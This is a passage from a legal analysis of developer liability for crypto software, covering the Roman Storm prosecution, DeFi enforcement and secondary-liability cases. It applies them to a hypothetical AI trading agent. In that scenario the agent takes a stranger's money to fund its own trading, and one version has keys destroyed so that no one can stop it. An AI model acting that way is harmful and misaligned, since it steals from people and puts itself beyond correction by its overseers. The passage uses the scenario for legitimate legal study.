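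That distinction is not entirely convincing. Storm's jury deadlocked on whether he had conspired to launder money, and it convicted him only on a charge under the section that worried Lewellen. O'Connor could answer that (C) requires knowledge of criminal funds, and Lewellen had no reason to expect any before launching. But if thieves later used Pharos and he heard about it, he would face Failla's question to Arad about when running a lawful tool becomes a crime. Under O'Connor's ruling, a policy that the government can revoke is enough to block a developer's suit. After the ruling, Lewellen urged Congress to pass one of the pending bills to protect developers.

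### Code as speech

If publishing code is speech, the First Amendment might protect a developer even where section 1960 applies. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1996), a challenge to export controls on encryption software, a federal judge in California saw "no meaningful difference" between computer languages and German or French. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech because programmers read it, but held that its capacity to instruct a computer is not speech. The court therefore upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

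Failla followed *Corley*. She said that "the functional capability of code is not speech", and that the laws against money laundering, unlicensed transmission and sanctions evasion have nothing to do with suppressing ideas. Courts review such laws far less strictly than laws aimed at the content of speech. They allow them to burden some speech if they serve a substantial government interest and do not burden much more speech than necessary.

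Coin Center argues that *Corley* is no longer good law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a case about selling records of what doctors prescribe, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech without asking how expressive it was. Coin Center concludes that software should receive at least as much protection. But it concedes that no court has explicitly overruled *Corley*, and a trial judge in New York generally has to follow the Second Circuit until that happens. The two cases are also compatible, because people bought the prescription records to read them, whereas Tornado Cash's users mostly wanted the program to do something.

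Storm also made a better free speech argument in his motion for acquittal. He argued that if prosecutors say he should have rewritten the protocol to identify its users, they are objecting to what his code contained, and the stricter test should apply. This argument has some force against a conviction for publishing the pools, but much less against one for hosting a website and promoting a service, which a person can do without writing code. Failla set the constitutional questions aside at the April hearing.

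A federal court in New Jersey made a similar distinction in *Defense Distributed v. Platkin*, a dispute over computer files for making guns. It separated expressive from functional code and suggested that functional code may get less protection, according to JD Supra's article of the same name. The closest ruling for AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over her son's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

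The developer of an AI agent would have trouble extending the speech defence from code to model weights. *Corley* protected source code because people can read it and learn from it. Model weights are a long list of numbers that no one reads that way, although researchers do study them and publish what they find. The defence is even weaker for the agent's own actions, because a transfer of stolen money expresses nothing that a prosecutor would want to suppress.

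### Operating and publishing in the three versions

The developer in version A of the trading agent is in much the same position as Storm. Prosecutors used Storm's website, fees and power to turn users away against him, and this developer has all three. An agent that moves money for anyone who asks is also transferring funds on behalf of the public. In harm (i), where a thief has the agent move stolen money, the developer's main protection is that (C) requires knowing that the funds are criminal. This developer learns about the theft only afterwards, so the first transfer is probably not a crime. If the developer then keeps the website open while more stolen money comes in, Arad's argument applies, and a court would have to decide whether knowing that some customers are thieves is enough.

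A developer who works alone also has a defence that Storm did not. A conspiracy needs at least two people, and an AI agent is not legally a person, so a developer cannot conspire with the agent. Prosecutors could still charge the developer under section 1960 with running an unlicensed money transmitting business, which one person can do alone.

The developer in version B, who publishes only the code and weights, has the strongest position. Arad conceded that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime, FinCEN's guidance exempts people who only supply software, and whatever protection the First Amendment gives to publishing applies here. If anyone is running a money transmitting business, it is the person who deploys a copy. The developer's position would weaken if they kept releasing better versions after learning that thieves were using the agent, although Failla doubted that improvements useful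 to everyone could amount to a conspiracy.

Section 1960 does not fit harm (ii), where the agent takes a stranger's money to fund its own trading. The agent is not transferring anything on behalf of the public, and the developer did not know about the theft.

In version C the developer funded and started the agent, which goes beyond publishing code. But the acts that Arad called criminal came after Storm knew about the thieves, and this developer does nothing after launch. It would be hard to show that the developer knew, before destroying the keys, that particular money would be stolen. A Dutch court that followed the Pertsev judgment could ask instead whether misuse was obvious at launch and whether the developer accepted that risk. It might then count the destruction of the keys against the developer, since someone who wanted to be able to intervene would have kept them.

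## Who counts as the operator: enforcement against DeFi

Storm's jury had to consider what he knew about thieves. Financial regulators can often skip that question, because running an unregistered exchange is unlawful even if every customer is honest. But they still need to show that somebody ran it, which is hard in decentralized finance (DeFi), where smart contracts provide trading, lending and payment services. In six settlements between 2018 and 2024, all involving protocols that had a website, two American agencies held the people and companies around the code responsible.

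### EtherDelta's founder

In July 2016 Zachary Coburn, who had worked for an options trading firm, deployed a smart contract called EtherDelta and opened a website for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and other investments, describes the system in its 2018 order *In the Matter of Zachary Coburn*. A user posted an offer to trade ether for another token, and the website stored it in an order book on a central server. When another user clicked on the offer, the smart contract checked that both had enough funds and completed the trade. Coburn charged the person who accepted the offer 0.3% of the trade.

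Some of the tokens were securities, so an exchange for them had to register or qualify for an exemption. Under the SEC's rules, an exchange brings together the orders of multiple buyers and sellers and uses fixed methods by which those orders interact. The SEC found that the website, order book and smart contract together did this. Coburn had told users that EtherDelta was decentralized because no owner held their funds, but the SEC's definition does not depend on who holds the funds.

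The SEC found that EtherDelta had broken the law and that Coburn had "caused" the violation. It had to show only that he "should have known" his actions would contribute, which is much easier to prove than the knowledge of criminal funds that prosecutors needed against Storm. The SEC relied on the facts that he had founded EtherDelta, written and deployed its contract, and had sole control of its operations. His admin key could change only the fees and the account that received them, so most of that control must have come from the website and the server. Coburn paid $313,000 in profits and interest and a $75,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

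He had agreed to sell EtherDelta in November 2017 and stopped collecting fees on 16 December. The SEC sought to hold him responsible only for trading on the platform up to 15 December.

### bZeroX and the attempt to hand over control

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The law it enforces, the Commodity Exchange Act, also covers some leveraged trades, in which a customer trades with borrowed money, multiplying gains and losses. If a business offers such a trade in a commodity to ordinary customers and does not deliver the commodity within 28 days, the trade generally must take place on a registered exchange. The CFTC treats bitcoin and ether as commodities.

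The bZx protocol offered leveraged trades to anyone with an Ethereum wallet. The CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner* gives the example of a trader who expects ether to rise against DAI, a token pegged to the dollar. The trader deposits ether as collateral. A smart contract then borrows DAI from a pool that other users have funded, buys more ether with it, locks up the ether, and gives the trader a token representing a position that gains or loses five times the change in price.

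Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran the protocol through their company, bZeroX. The company advertised on its website that users did not have to verify their identities, and it collected roughly $550,000 in fees. The founders held admin keys that let them rewrite the contracts, pause trading and redirect the money in them. They used the keys several times to halt trading and withdrawals after apparent thefts. The CFTC found that bZeroX had offered illegal leveraged trades, acted as an unregistered futures broker and failed to check its customers' identities. It held both founders liable under a provision that covers people who control a company and either knowingly induce its violations or do not act in good faith.

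On 23 August 2021 the founders transferred the protocol and its keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". The plan failed because the founders had only changed who held the keys. Token holders could still vote to alter the contracts, spend the treasury and pay for marketing. Bean and Kistner proposed and voted for some of these measures.

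In September 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and sued the DAO (CFTC, 2022). The settlement made the founders personally liable for what the DAO had done, on a new theory. The CFTC called the DAO an unincorporated association, a group that people form by consent for a common purpose without a charter. It said anyone who voted their tokens to influence a decision became a member. Under this theory, each member was liable for the DAO's debts, as a business partner would be, because the DAO was run for profit.

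In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) accepted the case against the company and agreed that the DAO had to obey the law. But she found no basis in the Commodity Exchange Act for punishing people merely for being members. The Act holds a person liable for someone else's violation in three situations: when the violator is their agent, when they willfully assist the violation, and when they control the violator. The CFTC instead relied on three state-law cases between private parties, two about contracts and one about a personal injury.

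Mersinger also gave the example of two token holders, one who votes once on a matter unrelated to trading law and one who abstains. Only the voter would become liable for all of the DAO's violations. People who wanted the DAO to start obeying the law would therefore be safer not voting. She thought the CFTC could have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, since they had set up the DAO to carry on the same business and had kept promoting it. That charge seems right for the founders. It would have left the CFTC without an easy claim against ordinary voters, which was probably part of what she wanted.

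### Two ways to sue a DAO

A lawsuit needs a defendant that the law recognizes and that the claimant can notify. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the CFTC delivered its complaint through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in the DAO's online forum. Industry groups objected that this was not proper notice and that a DAO was only a technology. Judge William Orrick, of the federal district court in northern California, told the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder as well, and it served Bean and Kistner. In December 2022 he ruled that the notice was adequate and that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association.

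Under the California test that Orrick applied, a group is an association if its members share a common purpose and act under a common name, and if fairness requires the law to recognize the group. Meeting this test makes the DAO itself a defendant, so a judgment can reach its treasury, but it does not make each member pay.

Partnership law can make the holders of a protocol's tokens personally liable. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost about $1.7 million sued over a hack in which a thief tricked a bZx developer into giving up keys and stole about $55 million. They alleged that the people behind the protocol had been negligent about security. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns, of the federal district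 court in southern California, held that the users had plausibly alleged a partnership among the token holders. The alleged partners included the founders and two investment firms.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned a service that pools ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. Andrew Samuels lost money on its token and claimed that the DAO had sold him an unregistered security. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, in northern California, held that Lido DAO could be a general partnership. He let the claim proceed against three venture capital firms that had allegedly taken a meaningful part in governing the DAO, but dismissed a fourth investor because the complaint did not allege enough participation.

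The three cases leave a token holder unsure what creates liability. The CFTC looked for a vote, Burns accepted the allegation that investors held tokens carrying governance rights, and Chhabria wanted meaningful participation. Chhabria's test is the most convincing because it comes closest to identifying who ran the business, but a small holder who votes once still cannot know whether that makes them liable.

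### Opyn, ZeroEx, Deridex and Uniswap Labs

In September 2023 the CFTC (2023) announced settlements with three companies that had each developed and deployed a protocol and offered a website or app for using it:

- Opyn offered a token that tracked the square of ether's price. It blocked visitors with American internet addresses, but the CFTC found that this did not actually keep Americans out. It paid $250,000.
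- Deridex offered "perpetual contracts", leveraged bets on relative prices that have no end date, and took no steps to exclude Americans. It paid $100,000.
- ZeroEx ran an app called Matcha, on which people could trade leveraged tokens that an unrelated company had issued. It paid $200,000.

The CFTC charged all three with offering illegal leveraged trades, and also charged Opyn and Deridex with registration and customer-identification failures. Mersinger dissented again. Proskauer's *CFTC Wades into DeFi Enforcement Again* reports that she described the cases as essentially registration violations, with no sign that anyone had misused customers' money or harmed the protocols' users.

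ZeroEx had not created the tokens at issue in its case, and a year later the CFTC took this reasoning further in *In the Matter of Universal Navigation Inc. d/b/a Uniswap Labs* (2024). Uniswap Labs had helped to develop and deploy a trading protocol made of smart contracts that, like the Tornado Cash pools, were "non-upgradable". Anyone could create a pool for any pair of tokens and trade against it at a price the contract calculated. The company's website gave access to hundreds of pools, including a few for leveraged tokens issued by others, one of which was the token that tracked the square of ether's price. Those tokens made up less than 0.25% of the website's trading volume, and Uniswap Labs earned no trading fees on them.

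The CFTC gives the basis for liability in a footnote, where it interprets the person who "offers" a leveraged trade to include anyone who facilitates the leverage. Uniswap Labs, which paid $175,000, met this standard by running a website that gave buyers access to leverage from third parties, even though people could also reach the same pools through other companies' websites.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs* (2024) objected that the CFTC kept bringing cases under rules written for centralized markets without explaining how a DeFi protocol could comply with them. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on DeFi Enforcement Action* (2024) argued that the record did not describe the leveraged tokens well enough to show that the CFTC had authority over them. Neither objection is about who operated the protocol. The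 order also does not concern fraud by token issuers, which was the subject of a private suit, *Risley v. Uniswap*.

### The Coinbase wallet ruling

A court rejected a similar attempt by the SEC in a contested case. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, also offered Coinbase Wallet, software that let people keep their own keys and trade on decentralized exchanges. The SEC alleged that offering the wallet made Coinbase an unregistered broker, someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for other people. Judge Failla dismissed that claim in March 2024, six months before her telephone ruling in Storm's case, but allowed most of the SEC's case about Coinbase's main trading platform to continue.

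Failla reasoned that Coinbase did not control wallet users' assets or trades. The software helped them compare prices, but the SEC had not alleged that Coinbase negotiated for them, recommended investments or held their money. Coinbase charged a 1% fee, but she did not think that was enough to make it a broker.

Control therefore mattered to Failla in *Coinbase* but not in Storm's case, because section 1960 is worded more broadly than the definition of a broker. As the CFTC reads it, "offer", the word in its Uniswap order, is also broader than the SEC's "broker". No judge tested that reading, because Uniswap Labs settled.

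### What the cases have in common

These cases carry little weight as precedent. The companies and founders settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC's order against Coburn expressly binds nobody else. Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which takes the claimant's uncontested factual allegations as true. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website to close. His earlier ruling on notice carries more weight because the industry groups had argued against it. In *Sarcuni*, *Samuels* and *Coinbase*, the judges also assumed that the allegations were true, and a district court's ruling does not bind other judges.

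The settlements are better evidence of what regulators look for. A dash in the table means the CFTC did not mention that fact in the announcement or order described above.

| Case | Wrote or deployed the contracts | Ran a front end | Held admin keys | Earned fees | Voted in a DAO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EtherDelta (Coburn) | Yes | Yes | Over fees only | Yes | No DAO | $388,000 |
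| bZeroX, Bean and Kistner | Yes | Yes | Yes, until August 2021 | Yes | Founders, after August 2021 | $250,000 |
| Ooki DAO | Took them over, added some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its members did | $643,542 by default |
| Opyn | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | $250,000 |
| Deridex | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | $100,000 |
| ZeroEx | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | $200,000 |
| Uniswap Labs | Yes | Yes | Contracts not upgradable | Not on the leveraged tokens | – | $175,000 |
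| Coinbase Wallet | No | Yes | No | Yes | No DAO | Claim dismissed |

In Uniswap Labs, the CFTC did not treat admin keys or fees as necessary for a violation. But every defendant that paid had a front end, and almost all had also written and deployed the contracts, so these cases don't establish that either activity is enough for liability on its own. Coinbase won, and it is the clearest example of a company that ran only the interface.

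### How policy changed in 2025 and 2026

Both agencies retreated after the change of administration in January 2025. In February the SEC dropped the rest of its case against Coinbase and closed an investigation of Uniswap Labs without bringing charges. In June it withdrew a proposal to widen the definition of an exchange, which could have covered many DeFi protocols. Pham, who had dissented in the Uniswap case, became the CFTC's acting chair and told its staff to stop making policy through enforcement.

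In 2026 the agencies' staff began to say what makers of interfaces may do. On 17 March the CFTC's staff said it would not recommend action against Phantom, a wallet app maker, for failing to register as a broker. Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers* explains that Phantom may introduce users to particular trading firms, share those firms' revenue and charge a fee per transaction, all of which earlier staff letters to software vendors had prohibited. The relief has ten conditions and lasts until the CFTC makes a rule or issues guidance. Newsroom America reports that in September the staff extended similar relief to other providers of "passive software".

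The CFTC staff's no-action position on wallet software would not have helped bZeroX or Uniswap Labs much. It covers software for trading with registered firms and exchanges, according to the CFTC announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Position To Self-Custodial Crypto Asset Wallet Software Provider* (2026). But the DeFi protocols' offence was to offer leveraged trades outside a registered exchange.

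On 13 April, the SEC's staff issued a broader statement on websites, apps and wallets that help people prepare and submit trades from wallets they control themselves, according to Pillsbury's *SEC Staff Statement Crypto Trading Interfaces*. The staff will not object if a provider that meets twelve conditions does not register as a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). For example, the provider must disclose how it routes trades and must not exercise discretion. It may charge users per transaction but may not take payments from trading venues for sending them orders. Providers that negotiate trades, recommend investments, hold users' funds or execute trades get no relief. Most of these activities resemble those Failla had found missing from the SEC's case against Coinbase.

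The statement does not bind courts or the SEC itself, and it expires after five years. Private investors can still sue. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, raised concerns about the statement's process and substance in its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026).

The Clarity Act, which would have divided authority over cryptocurrency between the two agencies, failed to move forward in Congress. Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* reports that the CFTC has turned to an existing statute to claim some authority over ordinary cryptocurrency trading. Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* reports that in October the agency asked for comments on a framework for leveraged cryptocurrency transactions. All of the CFTC's DeFi cases involved such transactions, so a final rule could matter more to developers than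 the settlements do.

### The trading agent and its operator

The trading agent raises these issues only if it does regulated business, such as offering customers leveraged trades or trading securities for them. An agent that buys and sells with its own money is a trader and does not need to register as an exchange. Moving stolen money (harm i) and taking a stranger's money (harm ii) are not registration violations, and none of these settlements compensated a theft victim.

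The developer in version A launched the agent, runs its website and collects fees. All three facts counted against Coburn, and the CFTC needed only the first two in its case against Uniswap Labs. The 2026 policies probably would not protect this developer, because they cover passive software, and an agent that chooses trades exercises discretion. It may also hold customers' money in its own wallet. The agent is closer to a fund manager or an investment adviser than to an exchange or a wallet, and none of these cases tested the separate registration rules for those professions.

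In version B, the developer published the code and weights but deployed nothing. No defendant in the table resembles this developer. A regulator would more naturally pursue whoever deploys a copy and builds a website for it.

The developer in version C deployed and started the agent, so this case is like Uniswap Labs without its website. The SEC's theory that Coburn "caused" a violation fits only partly. A developer can know before launch that an agent will offer unregistered trades, but the SEC also relied on Coburn's control of the daily business, and its case covered only the time before he left. Unlike Kistner, this developer has actually left nobody in charge. If a regulator did win, it could collect a penalty, but an order to stop would have no effect on the agent.

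Suppose the developer gives the keys to token holders, who vote on the agent's goals, spending limits and upgrades and share its profits. A victim of harm (ii) could try to sue this DAO as an association, as the CFTC did, and collect from its treasury. To reach the members' own money, the victim could argue that they are partners. The claim would be easiest to state if it resembled *Sarcuni*, where the alleged fault was human carelessness about security. For example, a court could assess the token holders' vote to remove a spending limit without deciding whether the agent's theft counts as their act. A developer who kept some tokens and voted them would be exposed too.

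Mersinger's objection is stronger here than it was for Ooki DAO. If only a vote can stop the agent, making voters liable discourages people from voting to stop it. Under the CFTC's theory, a holder who learns of the theft and votes to shut the agent down would become a member by voting. Under Chhabria's test, someone whose only participation was that vote would probably not be liable, though no court has decided such a case.

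## Helping someone else's wrong: secondary liability

A theft victim who cannot find the thief may sue the developer whose software the thief used. Under secondary liability, the victim must show that the developer wrongfully helped with the theft, but not that the developer ran an exchange or a money transmitting business. American courts have made secondary liability hard to prove against people who supply the same product to everyone.

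### What the victim has to prove

Three forms of secondary liability matter most for developers:

- **Aiding and abetting.** Somebody committed a wrong, the defendant knew about it, and the defendant gave substantial help. These are New York's elements for aiding a fraud, according to the National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026).
- **Contributory liability.** In copyright law, somebody infringed a copyright using a service that the defendant provided, and the defendant intended people to use it that way.
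- **Inducement.** The defendant actively encouraged the wrong through specific acts, such as advertising. In copyright law, this is one way to prove contributory liability.

All three require a primary wrong, meaning one that somebody else committed. The victim can sue the helper without suing or even identifying that person, but the person has to exist.

The outcome usually depends on exactly what the defendant knew and whether the defendant acted. Knowing that some taxi passengers are criminals is different from knowing that the passenger in the back seat has just robbed a bank. Driving that passenger away is also different from failing to call the police. In New York, inaction counts as substantial help only if the defendant meant it to aid the wrong, or consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act.

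### From video recorders to guns

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the latest of five decisions that set the limits of secondary liability. In the first, *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), copyright owners sued over the Betamax video recorder. People could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later, but they could also use it to make illegal copies for sale. A lower court held the manufacturer liable, partly because it thought infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use. The Supreme Court reversed because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The manufacturer could have expected some buyers to infringe, but that did not make it liable.

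*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that also had lawful uses. The Court held that a jury could still find its distributors liable because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, had not filtered out infringing files, and earned more as use of the software grew. The Court added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself, so a missing safeguard can only support other evidence of bad intent.

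The next two cases concerned aiding and abetting in general, so they are more relevant to a theft than the copyright cases are. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies had hosted and recommended the group's posts and had not done enough to remove them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because an aider must "consciously and culpably" take part in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies had given the group no special treatment, and their services had only a remote connection to the attack. *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Croke Fairchild, adds that the Court considered the recommendation algorithms to have treated all content alike.

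In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. The Court had "little doubt" that some illegal sales occurred and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular criminal sale, so it had to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance" instead, which it failed to do. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers supplied the cartels.

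### What *Cox v. Sony* requires

Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement, each identifying a subscriber's connection. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and could terminate an account after 13 notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox said its system had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

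A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a reassessment of the damages but upheld contributory liability, because Cox had supplied a service knowing that the recipients would infringe. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

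- the provider induced infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts;
- the provider offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it satisfies neither test. Cox won because it had discouraged infringement and because people use the internet for many lawful purposes. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability.

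Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Thomas did not answer her example of a customer who asks for a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut off the old one after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the second provider can sell the connection without risking liability.

Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, the law can treat that person as intending the shooting. Cox's knowledge was much less specific. A notice identified a connection but not whether a parent, a child or a neighbour with the password had used it, and some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

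Strictly speaking, the two-part test applies only to copyright. The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, and Thomas was reluctant to expand what earlier cases had read into it. A state court hearing a claim about stolen cryptocurrency could follow something like Sotomayor's approach, in which specific knowledge can matter a great deal.

### *Risley v. Uniswap*: the developers as sellers

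The leading case on secondary liability for DeFi developers began in April 2022, when Nessa Risley sued over losses on tokens she had bought through the Uniswap protocol. Five other investors joined her in suing Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams, and three venture capital firms that had invested in it, and they later added the Uniswap Foundation as a defendant. The tokens' issuers were anonymous.

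Many of the alleged frauds were "rug pulls", which exploit the way Uniswap sets prices. Each pool holds two tokens, and the smart contract keeps the product of their quantities constant. Suppose an issuer creates a pool with 10 ether and 1,000 new tokens, for a product of 10,000. Ignoring fees, a buyer who adds 10 ether receives 500 tokens, because the pool then holds 20 ether and 500 tokens, and the product is still 10,000. The issuer then withdraws everything in the pool, including the buyer's 10 ether, and the buyer is left with 500 tokens and nobody to sell them to.

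The investors first argued that the developers had themselves broken securities law. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, Failla (2023), the judge who later presided over Storm's trial, assumed that the tokens were securities but rejected both of the investors' federal theories.

One theory relied on a statute that lets people cancel contracts violating the Securities Exchange Act. The investors said each trade was a contract with the developers, who had written the smart contracts involved. Failla replied that the developers' code applied the same formula to every pair of tokens and could carry out lawful trades. The fraud came from the issuers, some of whom had written harmful terms into their own tokens' code. One had allegedly disabled the function that let buyers sell. Failla wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the author of a platform's code liable under this statute for someone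 else's misuse of the platform.

The other theory was that the developers had sold unregistered securities. A seller in this sense either passes ownership to the buyer or successfully solicits the purchase for financial gain. Failla held that the developers never owned the tokens in the pools, and that Adams's posts calling the protocol secure were too remote from the purchases. She compared the claim to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a fraudulent stock. The comparison favors Uniswap, because a stock exchange sets standards for the companies it lists, while the protocol accepted any token.

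The investors also compared the developers to a company whose flawed self-driving cars injure people. Failla thought the case was more like suing the payment app Venmo over a drug deal that someone used it to pay for. She also saw merit in the defendants' comparison to a person who uses a self-driving car to rob a bank. In such cases, she wrote, "third-party human intervention causes the harm, not the underlying platform". She dismissed the federal claims permanently and left the state claims for a state court.

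### Why the appeal set no precedent

On 26 February 2025, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*. The three judges agreed that the smart contracts were at most "collateral" to the frauds, and compared them to a general user agreement. They applied Failla's phrase "defies logic" to "a drafter of a smart contract".

People who favour legal protection for developers often quote this passage, but it comes from a summary order. According to the order's heading, such rulings "do not have precedential effect". Lawyers may cite the order, and a trial judge may find it persuasive, but no court has to follow it. The passage also covers only the Exchange Act and misuse by a third party, so it is not a general rule that people who write code are not liable.

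The judges also sent the state claims back to Failla. Federal courts can hear large class actions between citizens of different states, even if no federal claim remains, and Uniswap Labs and Adams conceded that she should consider the claims.

### *Risley v. Uniswap*: the developers as helpers

In May 2025 the investors filed a new complaint against Uniswap Labs and Adams alone. It accused them of aiding and abetting fraud and negligent misrepresentation, violating three states' consumer protection laws, and being unjustly enriched. According to Croke Fairchild, the investors alleged that about 98% of the tokens traded through the company's website were scams. They said the company knew this, did not check issuers' identities, and had designed the system to earn fees.

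Failla dismissed the complaint permanently on 2 March 2026. According to DL News, she wrote that "despite three chances to get it right", the investors still had no plausible claim. The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action* (2026) reports that Adams called the dismissal a "good, sensible outcome".

To show that the developers knew about the frauds, the investors relied on complaints from users, warnings on social media and a study of fraudulent tokens. The complaints arrived after the losses, and the general warnings did not mention the tokens that the investors had bought. None of this showed that the developers knew about those particular frauds in time to have knowingly helped with them. The investors also argued that the developers had deliberately avoided finding out. According to National Law Review, the investors would have had to show that the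 developers suspected a fact, realized it was probable, and chose not to confirm it so that they could later deny knowing.

Failla held that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" was not substantial help, as quoted in Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* (2026). She compared Uniswap to a bank used by a money launderer and to WhatsApp when a drug dealer uses it to arrange a sale. She also noted that fraudsters accounted for only part of the activity on the exchange. That is compatible with the 98% figure, which counts tokens, because most of the trading could still have been in the legitimate 2%.

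The consumer protection claims failed partly because the company had publicly warned about scam tokens. This reasoning may be a little hard on some of the investors. According to the 2023 opinion, three of them had reached the website through a wallet app, and the complaint alleged that people who did so saw no terms or disclaimers. But Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the claims were also dismissed because the investors had not sufficiently connected the defendants' acts to their losses.

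The unjust enrichment claim failed because the investors had not shown that the developers gained anything from the frauds. Traders paid a 0.3% fee, but it went to the people who had supplied the pools with tokens. The code included a switch that could divert part of the fee, but nobody had turned it on. Uniswap Labs began charging a fee on its website only in October 2023, after the period covered by the case.

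### What would have changed the result

Evidence that Uniswap Labs knew of a specific fraud would have helped the investors most. Suppose a victim had shown the company that a particular issuer was about to empty a pool, and the company had then promoted that issuer's token. It would have knowingly done something to advance the fraud. If it had merely left the token on its website, the investors would still have had to show that the company meant to help the issuer or had a duty to act.

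That duty can come from another law. In *Lee v. Foris Dax Inc*, a woman sued Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, for aiding a fraud and receiving stolen property. The judge dismissed those claims because she had not shown that the company had actual knowledge or gave substantial help. But the judge let her argue that the company had broken its own duties under the Bank Secrecy Act and so violated California's unfair competition law. Uniswap Labs paid the CFTC a penalty over leveraged tokens on its website, in a case that did not depend on whether the company knew about any fraud.

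Croke Fairchild thinks the result could also have been different if the developers had kept admin keys, chosen which tokens to list, or collected fees on the trades. Fees would have mattered most to the unjust enrichment claim. Admin keys would make it harder for developers to claim they could do nothing, but being able to stop a fraud does not by itself create a duty to do so. Uniswap Labs already had some of this power, since it had blocked certain tokens on its website while they still traded on the protocol.

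Close involvement in someone else's business can also defeat the argument that a defendant was only a supplier or investor. Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of California Denies Dismissal of Aiding and Abetting Claim* (2026) describes *In re PowerSchool*, a case about a data breach at a software company. A judge let an aiding claim proceed against an investment firm that allegedly knew the company would breach a duty and substantially helped it do so. The firm had also allegedly directed operations and cut costs day to day. Uniswap Labs had no comparable relationship with the anonymous issuers.

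### *Cox* in Roman Storm's case

Storm's lawyers cited *Cox* in asking for an acquittal, and prosecutors answered in April 2026 that his case was different. The decision helps Storm rebut Arad's argument that running the mixer became a crime once he knew about the thieves. *Cox* holds that continuing to serve known wrongdoers is not enough for copyright liability, and it would be odd if a person could go to prison on weaker evidence than a record company needs to win damages.

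But *Cox* is a poor fit for the charge on which the jury convicted Storm, because running a business that violates section 1960 is a direct offence rather than help with someone else's. *Cox* helps him more on the undecided money laundering and sanctions charges, where prosecutors have to connect him more closely to what other people did with the mixer.

### The trading agent that helps a thief

In harm (i), where a user tells the agent to move stolen money, the thief commits the primary wrong, using the agent to do it. The developer in version A, who runs a website and collects fees, knew nothing about the first transfer and so is probably not liable for aiding it. General reports that thieves like to use the agent would not change this.

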